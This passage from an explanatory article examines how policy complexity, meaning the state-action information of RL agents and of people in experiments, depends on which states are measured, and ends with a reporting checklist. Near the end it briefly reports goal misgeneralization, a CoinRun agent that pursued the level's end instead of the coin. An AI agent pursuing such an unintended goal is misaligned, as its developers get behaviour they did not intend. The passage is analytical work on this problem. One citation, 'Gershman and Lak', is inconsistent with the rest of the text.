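| 0.05, 0.35, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.286 bits | 0.811 bits |
| 0.25, 0.35, 0.35, 0.05 | 0.811 bits | 0.286 bits |
| 0.25 each | 0.811 bits | 0.811 bits |

With the weights in the top row, X looks much simpler than Y. If the weights are reversed, Y looks simpler, and if they are equal, the two policies tie.

Suppose the top row describes the states X visits and the middle row those Y visits. An analyst who measures each policy on its own visits gets 0.286 bits for both and reports a tie. An analyst who measures both policies on the states from X's runs reports that X is simpler, and one who uses the states from Y's runs reports that Y is simpler.

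### A procedure for comparing policies

To find out whether one policy is simpler than another, an analyst can take these steps:

1. Choose one state variable for both policies, with the same set of actions, the same resolution and the same treatment of noise.
2. Run each agent and measure its policy over the states it visits.
3. Swap the records. Compute X's action probabilities in the states Y visited, and Y's in the states X visited. Recompute the action marginal each time.
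4. Measure both policies on a common reference distribution, chosen before seeing any results.
5. Compare the two policies under each set of weights. Repeat with new runs to see how much the figures vary by chance.

If X has the lower figure in every situation tested, the analyst can say that X's actions depend less on the chosen state in those situations. If the order changes, the report should say in which situations each policy had the lower figure. Swapping the visits also shows that two policies can tie despite large differences. On X's visits, X's figure is 0.525 bits lower than Y's, but the difference between the two sets of visits exactly cancels this.

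Researchers who compare behaviour in other ways already use parts of this procedure. *Graph-SND* (2026) measures how differently team members act by giving each pair of policies the same observations, pooled from all the agents' runs. *Learning to Score Behaviors for Guided Policy Optimization* (2019) compares policies on a "probe" distribution of states that need not come from any of them. If that distribution covers only the situations a user cares about, a distance of zero means the policies behave alike there. However, neither method shows which policy is simpler. For example, X and Y act differently in half of the states but have the same state–action information when the states are weighted equally.

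A reference distribution can include states that no agent would ever reach, where training gives little reason to trust a policy. For example, the agents of Wu and Sims start with equal values for all actions, so they choose every action equally often in a grid cell they have never entered. If the reference were full of such cells, the measurement would mostly reflect the starting values. *Policy Optimization with Sparse Global Contrastive Explanations* (2022) avoids unreachable states by running trajectories that switch between the two policies. More switches explore more states, but the computing time grows exponentially.

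*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) shows one way to do the last step. It ranks learned reward functions by their distance from the true one, using data from a random policy, an expert policy and a mixture of the two. Its own distance measure, EPIC, gave the same ranking for all three sources, although the distances varied by up to a factor of two. Under a further set of deliberately awkward distributions, EPIC's ranking changed for one, while another measure's ranking changed for all of them. An analyst could use the same test on policies to see how well a claimed order holds when the data distribution changes.

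If X's behaviour can be reproduced by altering Y's action, perhaps at random, without looking at the state, then by the data processing inequality X never has more state–action information than Y, for any choice of weights. For example, reversing one turn in ten at random makes the robot that always turns toward the object behave like the one that does so nine times out of ten. The four-state policies are not related in this way, because when Y goes right, X goes left in some states and right in others.

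### When the experimenter chooses the states

Laboratory experiments often have a built-in common reference. In *The Reward-Complexity Trade-off in Schizophrenia*, Gershman and Lai (2021) reanalysed an experiment with 49 patients (44 with schizophrenia and 5 with schizoaffective disorder) and 36 healthy controls with similar demographics. On each trial, a person saw one stimulus, chose one of three actions and learned whether the choice was right. Each stimulus had one right action. Each of the 13 blocks had two to six new stimuli.

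In blocks of the same size, patients and controls saw the same number of states, each about equally often, regardless of their choices. Policy complexity was lower in the patients (F(1,415) = 11.51, p < 0.001), and this difference did not vary significantly with the number of stimuli (p = 0.14). The group averages were between 0.3 and 0.7 nats (about 0.43 and 1.01 bits). Gershman and Lai also fitted curves relating reward to complexity. A single curve described both groups better than separate curves, so patients and controls with the same complexity earned about the same reward.

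The experimenter did not fully control how often each state occurred, because each stimulus appeared between 9 and 15 times, depending on how well the person was doing. The resulting differences in the states' weights matter little. If one of two stimuli appeared 9 times and the other 15, the highest possible information would fall only from 1 bit to 0.954 bits. *Modeling decision dynamics disentangles working memory, cognitive control and reinforcement learning* uses a newer version of the task that avoids this variation by showing every stimulus exactly 10 times per block.

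Learning speed is a more serious complication, because the figure for a block includes the trials on which people were still guessing. Suppose two people see each of three stimuli 12 times. One guesses for the first 3 showings of each stimulus and then makes no mistakes, while the other guesses for the first 6. Their expected figures over the block are 0.77 and 0.33 bits, although both end with the same policy. The group difference is good evidence that the patients' actions depended less on the stimulus over the whole block. But the patients also learned more slowly, so the difference doesn't show that they settled on simpler policies. Measuring only the last few showings would help to separate the two explanations, but would leave much less data.

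Comparisons between blocks of different sizes are harder, because the list of states itself changes. If a person is right 80% of the time and divides the errors evenly, the figures are:

| Stimuli in the block | I(S;A) at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2, with different right actions | 0.447 bits |
| 3, with different right actions | 0.663 bits |
| 6, two for each right action | 0.663 bits |

The measured information doesn't rise from three stimuli to six, because stimuli that call for the same action and get the same errors can be merged without losing information about the action.

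Gershman and Lai found that reward fell as the number of stimuli grew, while complexity showed no steady trend. They read this as a fixed resource spread over more states. But if six stimuli are split evenly among the three actions, a limit of 0.663 bits still allows 80% accuracy, the same as with three stimuli, so a fixed limit on I(S;A) would not by itself explain the lower reward. Part of the explanation may be that people fell further below the best reward possible at their complexity when there were more stimuli. For instance, someone who consistently chooses a wrong action for one stimulus adds to the measured information without earning any reward for it.

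Estimation error also changes with the number of stimuli. With nine showings of each stimulus, simple counting could overestimate the information by about 0.08 bits for two stimuli and 0.13 bits for six. Gershman and Lai instead used a Bayesian estimator, which starts from an assumption about how action probabilities are spread. They set its main parameter to 0.1. Liu and Gershman used a similar estimator but set the parameter to 0.01. Under Liu and Gershman's procedure, a person who responds perfectly to two stimuli shown nine times each would score about 0.99 bits with a setting of 0.01 and about 0.9 bits with 0.1. Results from studies with different settings are therefore not directly comparable, even if the tasks are identical.

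### When each agent produces its own visits

In a sequential task, an agent's actions determine which states it meets next, so two agents rarely share a distribution. MI-SARSA, the algorithm that Wu and Sims introduced, is a good example. It extends SARSA, a standard method that learns the value of each action from the reward it brings and the value of the action the agent takes next. MI-SARSA also keeps the running average of actions mentioned earlier, p(a). After each step it multiplies all the entries by 1 − λ and adds λ to the entry for the action just taken, so the average mostly reflects the last 1/λ or so actions. The agent then learns from a reduced reward:

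r − β [log π(a|s) − log p(a)]

Wu and Sims varied the penalty β between 0 and 5 and averaged the results over 50 random seeds. They trained each agent for 1,000 episodes, then ran 100 evaluation episodes and reported the agent's complexity as the average of log π(a|s) − log p(a) over the state–action pairs it visited during evaluation.

The Frozen Lake grid world was 8 × 8 and gave 10 points for reaching the goal, −10 for falling into a hole and −1 for each step. The Cliff Walking grid world was 4 × 12 and gave −1 for each step and −100 for stepping off the cliff. Agents with lower complexity earned fewer points in both.

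The running average inflates the expected figures. If an agent's successive actions were independent, the expected excess with four actions would be about 0.01 bits for λ = 0.01 and 0.11 bits for λ = 0.1. An agent in a grid tends to repeat the same move several times in a row, which makes the excess larger. Recomputing the action frequencies from the evaluation episodes would remove most of this error.

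It would not remove the effect of different visits, which can be large even in a grid this small. In Cliff Walking, the agent starts in the lower left corner, the goal is in the lower right corner, and the cliff fills the bottom row between them. Consider two deterministic policies that both reach the goal:

- The edge-walker goes up from the start, down in the last column and right everywhere else. It walks along the edge of the cliff and arrives in 13 moves.
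- The top-walker goes right along the top row, down in the last column and up everywhere else. It keeps as far from the cliff as possible and arrives in 17 moves.

| States used for the measurement | Edge-walker | Top-walker |
|---|---|---|
| Edge-walker's visits | 0.773 bits | 0.391 bits |
| Top-walker's visits | 0.978 bits | 1.290 bits |
| Equal weights on the 37 cells where an agent can act | 0.582 bits | 1.241 bits |

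Measured on their own visits, the edge-walker has 0.773 bits and the top-walker 1.290, so the more cautious route has the higher figure. The order is the same on the top-walker's visits and with equal weights, but it reverses on the edge-walker's visits, where the top-walker goes up almost every time. An analyst could fairly call the edge-walker's policy simpler over the grid as a whole, but not in every part of it.

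Some of the complexity difference in Wu and Sims's results could come from which states the agents visited, because their maps of the per-state divergence show large differences between cells. The divergence stayed high near the goal and the holes in Frozen Lake, and on the narrow path above the cliff in Cliff Walking. An agent that spends less time in those places will have a lower measured complexity even if its policy is the same.

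But the states visited can't explain all of the difference in the average, because the divergence fell to nearly zero over much of the grid as β increased. The action probabilities in many cells can all be close to one baseline only if they are close to each other, so the strongly penalised agents acted more similarly across those cells. The maps don't show how much of the difference comes from this change in behaviour.

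Researchers could test whether the gap in measured information between an agent trained with β = 0 and one trained with β = 5 comes from their policies or from the states they visited. They would measure each agent on the other's visits, and both on the cells that both entered often in training. If the gap stayed about the same, it would come mainly from the policies. If it shrank sharply when both agents were measured on the same visits, the difference in the states they visited would account for much of it.

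Some methods are meant to change which states the agent visits. *Robust Predictable Control* rewards agents for reaching states where they need little information. In one simulated driving task, agents trained to use fewer bits overtook fewer cars, and in another they left a larger gap to the car in front. An agent used more bits per observation when another car was within 15 metres, and keeping more than 30 metres away avoided those situations. These bits measure the information in the agent's internal representation, not I(S;A) itself. The lower figure is correct for the way these agents drive, but it gives little indication of what they would do if another car cut in front of them.

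### Does a simpler policy cope better with change?

Wu and Sims also tested agents in a series of 20 related grids, with 100 episodes of training in each. The Frozen Lake grids had different holes. Most of the Cliff Walking grids had three monsters in random places, and meeting one ended the episode. To measure the drop after a switch, Wu and Sims took the average return over the first 20 episodes in the new grid and subtracted the average over the last 20 episodes in the old one.

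Agents with little or no penalty lost the most at a switch. A larger β brought the change closer to zero, and sometimes made it positive. But in both tasks, the return at the end of each block fell steadily as β rose. Wu and Sims conclude that information penalties trade final performance for robustness, since agents with weak penalties specialise too much in one grid. They also note that a positive change doesn't necessarily mean that learning carried over. A strongly penalised agent may learn so slowly that it is still improving when the grid changes.

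An agent whose return drops less can still earn less after the switch. For example, an agent whose return falls from −20 to −30 still earns more in the new grid than one whose return stays at −40. Someone choosing an agent needs the return after the switch, which is the earlier return minus the drop.

The same ambiguity appears in the noise tests of Saanum and colleagues. When they added noise to the observations, LZ-SAC, which favours compressible action sequences, lost a larger share of its reward than SPAC, which favours predictable ones. LZ-SAC still earned the most reward at every noise level.

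Wu and Sims's switch test supports a claim about the penalty β. But linking robustness to state–action information would also require measuring that information in each new grid, because new holes and monsters change which states the agent visits and what it learns.

### Judging a claim that an agent is simple

If a developer reports that a trained agent has 0.3 bits of state–action information and calls its policy simple, the figure shows only that, in the states the agent visited, knowing the chosen state variable would have reduced uncertainty about its next action by 0.3 bits on average. Broader claims, including that the policy is simple, need more measurements.

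If the developer claims that the policy became simpler during training, the early and late versions should be compared on the states the early version visits, the states the late version visits, and a fixed reference set of states. Lower measured information for the late version in all three comparisons would support the claim. Testing a claim that the agent ignores a feature requires varying that feature independently of everything else and checking that it adds nothing to the measured information.

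A claim that low complexity is a lasting trait requires measurements in several tasks. Lai and Gershman had these from their three key-pressing tasks. In the control conditions, average complexity was about the same in all three. Individuals' complexity correlated between 0.43 and 0.57 across tasks. People with simpler policies in one task tended to have simpler policies in another, but complexity in one task accounted for only about a fifth to a third of the variation in another. Estimation error probably explains part of the rest. Lai and Gershman add that even a stable figure could reflect either a limit on what people can do or the effort they choose to make.

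Claims about goals are the hardest to support. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes how some developers might hope that, if human feedback is nearly right, the simplest way to fit it is to adopt the behaviour people intended. It cites evidence that neural networks fit simpler functions earlier in training. A low I(S;A) is not evidence for this hope, because the hope concerns the simplicity of the function the network has learned, while I(S;A) measures how much its actions vary with the state.

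A policy that learned an unintended goal can have less measured information than one that learned the intended goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a CoinRun agent that learned "go to the end of the level" instead of "collect the coin". If the coin is equally often to the left and right of the character, the actions of a policy that always moves right carry 0 bits of information about the coin's side, while the actions of a policy that moves toward the coin carry 1 bit. A developer who chose the policy with less measured information would choose the one that ignores the coin.

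Repeated measurements on such levels could show whether an agent's actions depend on the coin, but not whether its goal is to reach the coin or avoid it. The training method also affects whether an agent learns the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves that an agent can learn the wrong goal when training comes close to maximising the average reward across levels. In the paper's model, this cannot happen when training comes close to minimising the worst-case regret, which is the largest shortfall from the best possible reward on any level. An agent's state–action information does not show which objective its developers used.

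### A reporting checklist

The table below lists what a report should state, with the edge-walker as an example, and a symptom that can reveal when each item has been neglected. The state variable needs particular care because the choice can change what the reported value means, as it did when Gershman and Lak used the displayed stimulus rather than what the mouse perceived. If the value comes from recorded choices, the report should also give the number of decisions, the estimator and its settings.

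| Item | Entry for the edge-walker | Symptom of neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and its randomness | Deterministic, with no exploration noise | The figure jumps when someone switches the noise off |
| State variable | Grid cell | The figure changes when the analyst adds a feature that the agent can't sense |
| Resolution | Exact cells and four possible actions, with probabilities taken from the policy | The figure keeps rising as the bins get narrower, or stays close to log₂ of the number of recorded decisions |
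| Distribution | The 13 decisions on its own route | The figure changes with the starting position, although the policy is the same |
| Baseline | Action frequencies in those 13 decisions: up 1/13, right 11/13, down 1/13 | The average log-ratio is higher than H(A) − H(A\|S) for the same decisions |
| Common-reference value | 0.582 bits with equal weights on 37 cells, next to 0.773 bits on its own visits | Two agents change places when the analyst swaps their records |
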